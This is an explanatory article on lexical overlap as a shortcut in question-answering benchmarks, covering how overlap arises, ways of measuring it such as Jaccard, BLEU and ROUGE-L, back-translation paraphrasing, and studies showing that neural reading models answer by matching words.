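# Lexical overlap as a shortcut in question-answering benchmarks, and paraphrasing by back-translation to reduce it

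## What is lexical overlap, and why do benchmark questions have so much of it?

Question-answering programs take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, together with the texts or tables that contain those answers. A benchmark question often repeats the wording of the passage or table it is about. This repetition, called lexical overlap, lets a program find the answer by matching words, even if it can't interpret them. One remedy is back-translation, which rewords a question by translating it into another language and back.

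### Finding the source and reading it

Some benchmarks give the program a source, the passage or table from which it has to answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential benchmark of this type, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. The program receives each question with a paragraph, and the answer is a stretch of text in that paragraph.

In open-domain question answering, the program gets only the question and has to search for the answer. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) uses English Wikipedia cut into more than 13 million blocks, each containing over 2,000 stretches of text that could be the answer. Reading all of that closely for every question is impractical, so systems usually have a retriever that picks out the few passages or tables likely to hold the answer and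 a reader that produces the answer from them. In that paper, a candidate answer *s* in block *b* gets the score S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q) for the question *q*. The first term rates the block, and the second rates the stretch of text inside it. The system returns the candidate with the highest total.

The traditional retriever is BM25, a ranking formula that scores a document by the question words it contains, with rare words counting more. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each document into vectors and then compares them, so it can in principle connect "car" with "automobile".

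The standard scores for question-answering programs are exact match and F1, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the program's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that the program produced, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For example, SQuAD's human annotators disagreed on whether one answer was "movement of the monsoon trough" or "monsoon trough". If the first is the reference and a program returns the second, exact match is 0. P is 2/2 and R is 2/4, so F1 is 0.67.

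For retrievers, top-k accuracy (also written Hit@k) is the share of questions for which the right source is among the first k results. nDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives relevant documents in the first ten results less weight the lower they rank, usually by dividing each document's contribution by log₂(rank + 1). The sum is then divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. With a single relevant document, the score is 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third and 0 if it ranks eleventh.

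### Answering by counting words

In an invented example, the passage is "The harbour opened in 1871. Ada Brill painted the lantern room green in 1904. A storm closed the harbour in 1922." and the question is "Who painted the lantern room green in 1904?" A program that only counts shared words finds two in the first sentence ("the" and "in"), seven in the second and two in the third. It picks the second sentence, removes the words that also appear in the question, and returns what remains, "Ada Brill". The answer is correct, and the program would still find it if "painted", "lantern" and "green" were replaced with the same nonsense words in both the passage and the question.

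If the question is instead "Which person changed the colour of the lamp chamber?", the only word it shares with the three sentences is "the", which occurs in all of them, so the count is tied and the program can't choose between them. Anyone who knows what painting does and what a lantern room is can still answer.

Lexical overlap is the share of words, or word sequences, that a question has in common with the text or table that holds its answer. Several formulas measure it, and they do not always give the same result. In the example, it serves as a shortcut, meaning a cue that leads to the right answer without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) shows a real case from SQuAD. The question begins "Finding what helps to determine", the passage has a sentence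 beginning "Finding the key bed", and the answer is "the key bed".

Overlap can be useful, because people often search with words that appear on the page they need. Lee and colleagues trained their retriever to match a sentence with the text around it, but in one case out of ten they left the sentence in that text so that the retriever would also learn to match words. Overlap becomes a problem when benchmark questions have much more of it than questions from people who want to know the answer.

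### Where the overlap comes from

Much of the overlap comes from people writing questions with the passage in front of them. The survey *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021) covers 60 datasets, 37 of which used crowdworkers, people paid for small tasks online. These workers were commonly shown a passage and asked to write questions about it. SQuAD's workers had about four minutes to write up to five questions on a paragraph. To discourage copying, Rajpurkar and colleagues, who built SQuAD, asked workers to use their own words, repeated the request above every paragraph and disabled copy and paste.

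These measures partly worked. When Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of the questions by hand, every one differed in some way from the sentence that answered it. But the most common difference, found in 64% of cases, was in sentence structure, which doesn't affect a program that only counts words. Synonyms replaced important words in only a third of cases. Other benchmark builders, such as those behind NewsQA, hid the passage from the question writers. NewsQA's writers saw a news article's title and a short summary, and the full article became the source.

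In benchmarks built from tables, the overlap can enter before any person is involved. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, which pairs 80,654 questions with queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, over 24,241 Wikipedia tables. A program generated six random queries for each table. Each query names a column to report, sometimes with an operation such as counting, and sets conditions on other columns, normally with a value from one of the table's cells. A template turned the query into a crude question that contained the column names and cell values. A crowdworker then paraphrased the question while looking at the first four rows of the table, and two other workers checked that the paraphrase kept the meaning.

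One of the resulting questions is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" The table has columns headed "CFL Team" and "College", and "York" is an entry in the second. Apart from these words, the question contains little more than "how many". Zhong and colleagues discarded paraphrases within ten character edits of the crude question, but a worker could pass that filter by rearranging everything around the column names.

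*Embedding Individual Table Columns for Resilient SQL Chatbots* (Petrovski, Aguado and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 79% of WikiSQL's questions contain the exact name of the column that the query selects, 68% contain the name of at least one column used in a condition, and only 11% contain no exact column name. WikiSQL is still in use. *LLMSQL* (2025) describes it as a standard benchmark and aims to upgrade it for current language models. Open-WikiTable also reuses WikiSQL's questions, with back-translation intended to reduce the overlap.

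The newest source of overlap is the use of language models to write questions from a passage, now a cheap way to build a test set for almost any collection of documents. The set-up resembles SQuAD's because the model is given the passage when it writes the question. In *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark for searching patents on chemical formulations, about 69% of the vocabulary of a model-written query also occurs in its passage when rare words are given more weight.

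That figure has no human baseline, but a small classroom experiment compared exam questions from ChatGPT with an instructor's. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), ChatGPT's questions had an average similarity to the course textbook of 0.21, against 0.14 for the instructor's, though only 24 of the instructor's 32 questions had a ChatGPT counterpart.

Benchmark builders can reduce the overlap. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) treats copying from the evidence as the strongest objection to model-written queries, and addresses it with filters for copied word sequences and a paraphrasing step. As a check, it reports how often BM25 ranks a correct passage first. The rate is low for the model-written queries, but still higher than the 22.7% for a human-written comparison set.

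### Questions from people who had not seen the answer

If people reuse the answer's words in a question because they have seen the answer, then people who have not seen it should write questions with less overlap. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) applies this principle in a benchmark of 204,000 question–answer pairs in 11 languages. Questioners saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and had to ask something that they wanted to know and that this snippet did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet. For example, a questioner who saw the opening of the article on apples might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. A Google search on the question then supplied a Wikipedia article, and other annotators marked the answer in it or recorded that it contained no answer.

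To compare the result with older benchmarks, Clark and colleagues counted the words that a question shares with a window of 200 characters around its answer. They left out the 100 most frequent words, which are mostly of the "the" and "in" variety. The comparison was with two multilingual benchmarks whose questioners had seen the answer. MLQA contains SQuAD-like English questions and their translations. XQuAD consists of 1,190 SQuAD questions, with their passages, translated into ten languages. The average numbers of shared words were:

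| Language | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 1.29 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Russian | 1.13 | – | 0.16 |

The English row is the most informative because its XQuAD questions are SQuAD questions, with no translation involved. They share four times as many words with the text around the answer as TyDi QA's do. In the other six languages for which Clark and colleagues give a figure, TyDi QA's average ranges from 0.13 to 0.41 shared words.

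Because these are counts rather than shares, part of the gap may come from question length. A long question has more chances to repeat a word, and TyDi QA's English questions average only about seven words. Comparisons down a column are even less reliable, because Russian and Finnish words change form with their grammatical role, and an exact match misses a planet's name that has one ending in the question and another in the answer. TyDi QA isn't wholly free of word matching either, since a search engine chose the articles from the wording of the questions. These effects would have to be large to explain a fourfold difference, though, and the direction is the same wherever the benchmarks can be compared.

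### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

The obvious risk is that scores come out too high. When Petrovski and colleagues replaced column names with synonyms in about a fifth of WikiSQL's questions and retrained an existing system, SQLNet, its accuracy on the conditions of the query fell from 71.9% to 63.1%. (Some of the loss may come from clumsy substitutions.)

Model-written questions can also inflate a system's scores. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested the search component of a university chatbot on 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the university's pages, and on questions that students said they had needed answered. Top-5 accuracy was 0.82 to 0.90 on the generated questions and 0.53 to 0.55 on the 165 student questions that had a definite source page. Overlap is only one possible explanation for the gap. The students' questions were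 less than half as long as the generated ones, and they clustered on so few topics that always returning the same five popular pages would have scored 0.545.

Lexical overlap can change which system ranks first, because some systems depend on shared words more than others. Lee and colleagues found that BM25 was good enough on SQuAD and TriviaQA, whose question writers knew the answers. On three benchmarks whose question writers did not, a learned retriever beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points of exact match. Kucia and Gawlik report a smaller reversal. On generated questions, adding BM25 to their dense retriever raised top-5 accuracy from 0.849 to 0.896. On the students' questions, the combination scored 0.527, against 0.545 for the dense retriever alone, and took 1.7 times as long per query. A team that relied on the generated set would have chosen the slower system with no gain in accuracy on the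 students' questions.

Other evidence suggests that model-written questions can still be useful for comparing retrieval systems. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared search systems on 51 human queries and 31 model-written ones. nDCG@10 tended to be higher on the model-written queries, but the systems' ranking changed less than their absolute scores. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) found that human and model-written questions mostly led to the same choice of retriever settings, but not of the language model that writes the answers. However, all the settings were variants of one dense retriever, differing in how many passages it returned and how close a match it required. The study did not compare a dense retriever with BM25, where overlap would be most likely to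 change the ranking.

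## How is overlap measured, and what does a BLEU score say about it?

Researchers need to measure overlap to judge whether a benchmark has too much of it, or whether rewording has removed any. Most measures count shared words, but they differ in what counts as a word, how much of the source they use and what they divide the count by. Depending on these choices, the same question can score near the top of the scale or zero. Open-WikiTable uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that is harder to interpret.

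### Counting shared words

The most direct measure is question–context lexical overlap, which Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, define as

|Q ∩ C| / |Q|

The overlap score is the fraction of words in the question Q that also occur in the context C (the source). It is 1 if the source contains every word of the question and 0 if it contains none.

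Shinoda and colleagues illustrate lexical overlap with a two-sentence SQuAD passage. The first sentence ends "the iPod has also been accepted as a business device". The second lists institutions that use iPods for training, including "the Royal and Western Infirmaries in Glasgow, Scotland, where iPods are used". One question is "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?" It shares "where", "Royal", "and", "Western" and "Infirmaries" with the passage and scores 5/8, or 0.62. Another is "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", which scores 4/14, or 0.29. The denominators include punctuation marks, and one of the four matches in the recreation question is a comma. A question-generating program that received the same passage and answer produced "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?", which scores 7/11, or 0.64.

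Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, use the overlap coefficient instead:

|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Here A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two texts. A question is nearly always shorter than its source, so the denominator is usually the number of distinct words in the question, and the formula gives almost the same result as the previous one. The larger difference is that Bandel and colleagues reduce each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "used" matches "use", and leave out names, question words and function words such as "the" and "of". They call an overlap above 0.85 high, one above 0.4 and up to 0.85 medium, and anything else low.

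Jaccard overlap divides by all the distinct words in either text:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A long source therefore lowers the score. If a question has 12 distinct words and all of them occur in a table with 100 distinct words, question–context lexical overlap is 1 but Jaccard overlap is only 0.12. Jaccard overlap is better suited to texts of similar length. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching scientific literature, uses it to compare queries with the texts a retriever returns. In all 24 comparisons, a dense retriever returned texts that shared fewer words with the query after training on the task than before. *FormBench* applies the same formula to the sets of ingredients, properties and other technical terms in two patent passages. It uses passages with a Jaccard overlap of 0.30 to 0.50 as the hardest wrong answers.

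### What each choice does to the number

The table applies different rules to the two iPod questions. The first row is Shinoda and colleagues' own count.

| Rule | Infirmary question | Recreation question |
|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation | 5/8 = 0.62 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Words only | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Words only, as lemmas | 6/7 = 0.86 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Lemmas, without names and function words | 0/1 = 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
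| Words only, with just the answer's sentence as the source | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0/12 = 0 |
| Jaccard overlap, words only | 5/47 = 0.11 | 3/53 = 0.06 |

Stop words are very common words such as "the", "in" and "where". Shinoda and colleagues keep them, reasoning that even a shared stop word can help to locate the answer. Other researchers drop them because almost any long passage contains them, but this may leave few words to compare. In the recreation question, only "recreational", "use", "arena" and "find" are left, so a single match changes the score by 0.25.

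Matching words by lemma raises the score, as does stemming, a cruder method that cuts off word endings. With lemmas, "use" in the recreation question twice matches "used" in the passage. This would raise the question's score past 0.3, the line Shinoda and colleagues draw between hard and easy questions.

The choice of whether to lemmatize matters more in languages with many word endings, and *PolQA* (2022), a Polish benchmark, reports overlap both with and without lemmas. It also shows that overlap depends on how the passages were found. On average, the matching passage contained 35.6% of the question's lemmas when annotators searched for it by hand, and 51.5% when a word-matching retriever proposed it.

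Leaving out names affects the infirmary question most, since it removes every distinctive match and leaves only "located". A paraphrase usually can't replace a name, so a score without names is more useful for judging how well someone has reworded a question. But matching a name may be enough for a word-matching program to succeed, so a score that includes names is more useful for judging how well word matching could do.

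A longer source gives more chances for accidental matches. The three words that the recreation question shares with the passage are all in the second sentence, but the answer, "business", is in the first, so a program that followed the shared words would look in the wrong place. To avoid counting such matches, Clark and colleagues, who built TyDi QA, looked only at 200 characters around the answer. Bandel and colleagues used the sentence with the answer and one sentence on either side. For questions that the passage does not answer, they had to use the whole passage, so those questions have more chances to reach a given score.

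A high overlap score does not mean that word matching gives the right answer. One of Bandel and colleagues' questions is "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?" Without names and function words, it consists of "make" and "earl". Both occur in the passage, so the overlap is 1, but the passage doesn't answer the question. The word "make" comes from a sentence about Normans who "failed to make any headway into Wales", and the earl is Ralph, whom Edward appointed.

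### Rare words and word order

A measure can give common words less weight instead of dropping them. The usual weight is inverse document frequency, which *How Can AI Find My Model?* (2026), a study of search methods for simulation models, writes as log(N/df), where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. The weighted overlap is the total weight of the shared words divided by the total weight of all the question's words. FormBench's figure of about 69% is a weighted overlap of this kind.

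Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents. "Where", "is" and "and" occur in all of them, "Royal", "Western" and "located" in 1,000 each, and "Infirmaries" in 10. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 0 for words in every document, 1 for those in 1,000 documents and 3 for "Infirmaries". The infirmary question then has a weighted overlap of (1 + 1 + 3)/(1 + 1 + 3 + 1), or 0.83. Its overlap was 0 under Bandel and colleagues' rule, which leaves out names, although names are often the rarest words.

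None of these measures accounts for word order. ROUGE-L does, using the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Dividing the subsequence's length by the length of each text gives precision and recall, which F1 combines as it does for answers.

In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) paraphrase "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?" as "In which location is the Eiffel Tower situated?" The longest common subsequence is "the Eiffel Tower", so precision is 3/8, recall is 3/7 and ROUGE-L is 0.40.

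### How BLEU works

According to *TensorBLEU* (2025), Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive. BLEU compares a candidate text with a reference text. Originally, the candidate was a machine translation and the reference was a human translation. The calculation has three steps.

1. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, take all the sequences of n consecutive words (n-grams) in the candidate. The precision pₙ is the share of them that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, called clipping, a system could raise its score by repeating phrases that it was confident about, as Stap explains in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2025).
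2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product.
3. Multiply by the brevity penalty, BP. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller.

The whole formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "Who painted the lantern room green in 1904?" and the candidate is "In 1904, who painted the lantern room in green?", with capitals and punctuation ignored.

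| n | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every word except the second "in" | 8/9 |
| 2 | "in 1904", "who painted", "painted the", "the lantern", "lantern room" | 5/8 |
| 3 | "who painted the", "painted the lantern", "the lantern room" | 3/7 |
| 4 | "who painted the lantern", "painted the lantern room" | 2/6 |

The product of the precisions is 0.079, and its fourth root is 0.53. The candidate is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 0.53. If the candidate were just "Who painted the lantern room?", all four precisions would be 1, but the brevity penalty would be exp(1 − 8/5), or 0.55, so BLEU would also be 0.55.

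Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the score zero. "Which person changed the colour of the lamp chamber?" shares only "the" with the reference, so p₁ is 1/9, the other precisions are 0 and BLEU is 0. To avoid this, many implementations smooth the score by replacing the zeros with small positive values, which vary between implementations. Here, adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄ gives a BLEU of 0.12, while counting each zero as 0.1 of a match gives 0.02.

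Zeros are most common in short texts, and both questions and answers are short. *TABQAWORLD* (2026), which scored programs' answers to questions about tables, found that ROUGE followed accuracy more closely than BLEU did. It attributes this to short reference answers and to BLEU's reliance on exact word sequences.

The score also depends on how the software splits text into words. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings, on a scale from 0 to 100. Post released a standard implementation, SacreBLEU, to make scores comparable. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers still often compared scores without knowing how others had split the text. In its test, a different way of splitting the text and standardizing punctuation raised the scores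 of the same translations by several points.

### Two uses of BLEU

Researchers who reword benchmarks use BLEU for two purposes. They compare a question with its source to look for a shortcut, and treat a high score as a warning sign. They also compare the original question with its paraphrase to measure how much the wording has changed, with lower scores indicating more change.

A paraphrase can have a low BLEU score against the original question and still overlap more with the passage than the original did. Suppose the original question is "Which person changed the colour of the lamp chamber?" and the paraphrase is "Who painted the lantern room green?" BLEU between the two is 0 without smoothing, which suggests a thorough rewording. But if the passage says that Ada Brill painted the lantern room green, the paraphrase introduces a shortcut that the original did not have.

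BLEU suits the comparison of original and paraphrase fairly well, because the two are usually of similar length. In a study of how to make language models forget selected facts, Choi and colleagues had a GPT model paraphrase 1,017 test questions. With the original as reference and the paraphrase as candidate, BLEU averaged 0.205 and ROUGE-L 0.499. BLEU makes the rewording look more drastic than ROUGE-L does. One likely reason is that they told the model not to copy more than three words in a row. A paraphrase that follows this rule shares no four-word sequence with the original, which lowers BLEU even if most of the words remain.

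BLEU is a poor choice for comparing a question with its source because their lengths are so different. If a 12-word question is the candidate and a 100-word table is the reference, the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 100/12), or about 0.0007. BLEU can't be higher than that, even if the table contains the question word for word. With a 50-word table, the penalty is 0.04, which allows a score 64 times as high, so the score depends mainly on length. If a paraphrase lengthens the question from 12 words to 15, the maximum score for the 100-word table rises about fivefold, so BLEU can rise even though the question shares no more words with the table than before.

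If the table is the candidate and the question is the reference, there is no brevity penalty, but the precisions are tiny because at most 12 of the table's 100 words can match. Even if the table contains the whole question word for word, the precisions are 12/100, 11/99, 10/98 and 9/97, and BLEU is 0.11. A real table consists mostly of short cells and will rarely contain four consecutive words of a question. Without such a match, the score for a single question is zero unless smoothing is used, and a smoothed score is determined largely by the smoothing method.

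A BLEU score between question and source is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports which text was the candidate and how the score was smoothed. The paper should also say whether it averaged the scores of individual questions or pooled the counts first, since pooling leaves fewer zeros. *Open-WikiTable* (Kweon, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports that back-translation lowered the average BLEU between question and table from 0.073 to 0.066, but its main text doesn't say which was the candidate or how the score was smoothed. Question–context lexical overlap avoids most of these problems. If nine of a question's 12 words occur in the table, the overlap is 0.75 regardless of the table's length, although a longer table is more likely to contain some of the words by chance.

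### Similar wording, different meaning

A paraphrase is only useful if it still has the same answer, and BLEU can't establish that. Replacing "in" with "before" in "Who painted the lantern room green in 1904?" changes the meaning, but the precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, and BLEU is 0.71. This is higher than the 0.53 for the version that moved "in 1904" to the front and kept the meaning.

Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond BLEU* with PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs in seven languages with about 2,000 test pairs in each. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words. In some pairs they mean the same thing, and in others a different word order or a swap of two elements changes the meaning. For example, a related English collection pairs "Can a bad person become good?" with "Can a good person become bad?"

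Ranum and colleagues scored one sentence of each pair against the other and calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. BLEU-4, the usual version, which uses sequences of up to four words, had a mean AUC of 0.611. Its AUC was highest in English, at 0.705, and close to chance in Korean, at 0.534.

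They compared it with a measure based on question answering. A language model writes multiple-choice questions about one sentence and tries to answer them from the other sentence alone, with "not stated" as an option. The score is the share of correct answers. This measure had a mean AUC of 0.831 and did better than BLEU-4 in all seven languages.

PAWS-X was designed to be difficult for measures of word overlap, so BLEU may do better on the errors that ordinary paraphrasing produces. But BLEU also did poorly on a less artificial test, in which Ranum and colleagues used pairs of film and television subtitles that people had rated for similarity. From the least similar group of pairs to the most similar, the average BLEU-4 score rose only from 9 to 14 out of 100, while the question-answering score rose from 9 to 72.

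The question-answering measure doesn't guarantee that two sentences have the same meaning either. On the English PAWS-X pairs, it averaged 95.4% for true paraphrases but still 55.7% for pairs with different meanings, because most questions about a sentence can still be answered after one or two of its elements change.

Choi and colleagues also checked the meaning of their paraphrases by comparing vectors that a neural network computes for the original and paraphrased sentences. The average similarity was 0.929, but an average can hide individual errors. In one of their examples, the original question gives an author's date of birth as "05/11/1991" and the paraphrase gives "May 11, 1991". Another question in the same benchmark is about someone born on "08/09/1956", and its answer gives the date as 8 September. If both dates put the day first, the author was born on 5 November and the paraphrase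 gives the wrong date.

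## How do reading models answer by matching words?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers examined how neural reading models reached high scores on SQuAD and similar benchmarks. These models were small by today's standards, and most were trained on a single benchmark. Much of their success was consistent with a simple rule of matching words and checking that the answer is the kind the question asks for.

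### The right kind of answer near the right words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) call this rule the context/type matching heuristic in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*. It selects a stretch of text that fits the type of answer the question calls for, such as a time for "when", and has many of the question's words around it.

Their example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches generally. A later sentence lists "Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)" as examples. A careful human reader combines the two sentences to work out that the years are building dates. The heuristic needs only the later sentence. It looks for a time because the question starts with "When", and it picks 1688–1692 because that is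 the only one of the three date ranges that comes right after the church's name.

Weissenborn and colleagues built two programs around this idea. Both use two numbers for every word in the passage. The binary word-in-question feature is 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted feature also gives credit for similar words, and it favours words that are rare in the passage:

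sim(i, j) = v · (xⱼ ⊙ qᵢ)

weighted(j) = Σᵢ [exp(sim(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k))]

Here qᵢ is the vector for the i-th question word, xⱼ is the vector for the j-th passage word, ⊙ multiplies the two element by element, and v is a set of weights that the program learns in training. The sum over k covers all the words in the passage. For each question word, the formula divides one point among the passage words, and most of it goes to the words most similar to that question word.

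If only identical words counted as similar, a word's weighted feature would be the number of times it occurs in the question divided by the number of times it occurs in the passage. For the earlier passage about the harbour and the question "Who painted the lantern room green in 1904?", the word "lantern" would get 1. The word "in" occurs three times in the passage, so each occurrence would get only 1/3.

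The simpler program is a bag-of-words model, which largely ignores word order. It rates every stretch of up to ten words by adding a type score and a context score. For the type score, a small network compares the question's type phrase, such as "when" or "what year", with the words in and just around the stretch. For the context score, the program averages each feature over the 5, 10 and 20 words on either side, then multiplies the resulting 12 numbers by learned weights and adds them up.

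The other program, FastQA, feeds the passage words and their two features into an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word and can therefore use word order. FastQA can learn the heuristic, but its design doesn't restrict it to that. The table gives F1 on the development sets, the parts of a benchmark that researchers use to test a system while building it.

| Program | SQuAD | NewsQA |
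|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model with both features | 56.2 | 37.6 |
| LSTM without the features | 58.2 | – |
| LSTM with the binary feature | 71.8 | – |
| LSTM with the weighted feature | 73.8 | – |
| LSTM with both features | 74.9 | – |
| Complete FastQA, which also uses spelling | 76.3 | 56.4 |

Weissenborn and colleagues removed the two features only from the LSTM and only on SQuAD, where together they added 16.7 points. The complete FastQA reached 77.1 on SQuAD's test set, within a point of the best single system on the public ranking at the end of 2016. The bag-of-words model did much worse on NewsQA, whose question writers had not seen the article, than on SQuAD. Lower overlap could explain this, but NewsQA's articles are also more than four times as long as SQuAD's paragraphs, so they contain more wrong candidate answers.

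The 16.7 points don't all come from identical words. Without the features, the LSTM processes the whole passage before it has any information about the question, so almost any link between the two should help. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes *DrQA*, a system with a similar reader and two such links, one that marks identical words and another that connects similar ones, such as "car" and "vehicle". Removing either link lowered F1 on SQuAD by only 1.5 points, but removing both lowered it from 78.8 to 59.4. Either link alone was therefore nearly as good as both. For the link that marks identical words, this fits with how often SQuAD's questions repeat the passage.

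Weissenborn and colleagues also inspected FastQA's answers by hand. The heuristic accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. In one error, the question was about the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, and FastQA returned the date of the record high. Both dates were of the right type and had similar words around them.

### Scores at high and low overlap

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of the heuristic in 12 benchmarks. For each question, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, after stemming words and removing stop words. In SQuAD, where the average passage has about five sentences, this sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of the questions.

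They then tested BiDAF, a neural reader from 2016. Its F1 was 80.6 when the answer was in the most similar sentence and 66.4 when it was elsewhere. When they kept only the most similar sentence, F1 on the first group rose slightly, to 82.8. So for about three-quarters of SQuAD, BiDAF needed only a sentence that a simple word count can find.

Models could also use the type of answer a question called for, such as a date. BiDAF reached an F1 of 14.9 on SQuAD when given only the first word of each question, and 44.6 when given the first four. One question is about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, so the word "when" was enough to find the answer.

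For the first three benchmarks in the table, the model answers with a stretch of the passage, and the scores are F1. The other five are multiple-choice, and the scores are accuracy.

| Benchmark | Answers in the most similar sentence | Score on those | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 |
| MCTest | 33.5% | 33.1 | 34.9 |
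| RACE | 23.2% | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| MCScript | 17.7% | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| ARC Easy | 48.7% | 47.5 | 40.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 34.8% | 31.6 | 29.4 |

The gap vanishes or slightly reverses in MCTest, RACE and MCScript, but remains in the two ARC benchmarks, which consist of science exam questions. Its absence doesn't show that the reader understood the questions, though it could mean that multiple-choice questions test more than word matching. Sugawara and colleagues used a different reader for these benchmarks, and on MCTest it scored 34.3% overall, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 34.9% when it received only the first word of each question, so it made little use of the question and had little opportunity to match its words.

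Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran a related check by giving models only the question or only the passage. Models often did surprisingly well on other benchmarks, but SQuAD appeared better constructed. The SQuAD result is compatible with word matching, which needs both texts.

*Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rondeau and Hazen, 2018) compared six systems' answers to 10,570 SQuAD questions. All six gave an exactly correct answer to 5,874 of them, and none gave even a partly correct answer to 429. The number of question words within ten words of the correct answer separated these two groups with an AUC of 0.70. The text's reading difficulty made almost no difference. A standard readability formula separated the 5,874 easy questions from all the others with an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the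 count of nearby question words.

Rondeau and Hazen conclude that the systems behaved as if they listed every piece of text of an acceptable answer type, such as a date, and returned the one with the most question words nearby, though they doubt that the networks literally work this way. Answer type could override everything else. When the question was when Roman numerals would return to the Super Bowl's name, the correct answer was "Super Bowl LI", but all six systems returned the only date in the passage, that of an announcement.

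The same comparison is less clear for BERT, a 2018 language model that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before it trains on a benchmark. Shinoda and colleagues trained two sizes of BERT and measured exact match separately for SQuAD questions on either side of their 0.3 threshold.

| Model and question set | Low overlap | High overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, development | 72.3 | 80.7 | 8.4 |
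| BERT-base, test | 70.9 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| BERT-large, development | 78.7 | 87.1 | 8.3 |
| BERT-large, test | 77.9 | 79.3 | 1.4 |

The overall scores imply that only about 5% of the development questions and 7% of the test questions have low overlap, or roughly 500 and 800 questions. With so few questions, a gap of 2.3 points could be due to chance, but a gap of 8.4 points is unlikely to be. Most of the difference between the two sets comes from the high-overlap questions, on which BERT-base scored 7.5 points lower in the test set. Something other than overlap must have made the high-overlap test questions harder.

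The smaller gap implies that overlap with the whole passage only weakly predicts which questions BERT gets wrong. BERT may still have used shared words, since even a low-overlap question can share a few words with the text right next to the answer.

BERT could also match words that were similar but not identical. For the earlier question "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", BERT-base answered "entertainment", the passage's word for the recreational use that the question excludes.

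Even a large gap would not prove that a model relies on overlap, because low-overlap questions can be harder for other reasons. Sugawara and colleagues annotated samples from an easy and a hard part of each benchmark. The hard part contained questions that the model could not answer from their first two words and whose answers were not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. In SQuAD, 47.8% of the valid hard questions required knowledge from outside the passage, compared with 22.7% of the easy ones. A model that understood every sentence but lacked that knowledge would also do worse on the hard questions.

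### Moving the shared words

To test whether a model relies on a passage's meaning or on word matching, an experimenter can place the question's words near a wrong answer without changing the right one. A model that relies on meaning should keep its answer, while one that relies on word matching should often switch.

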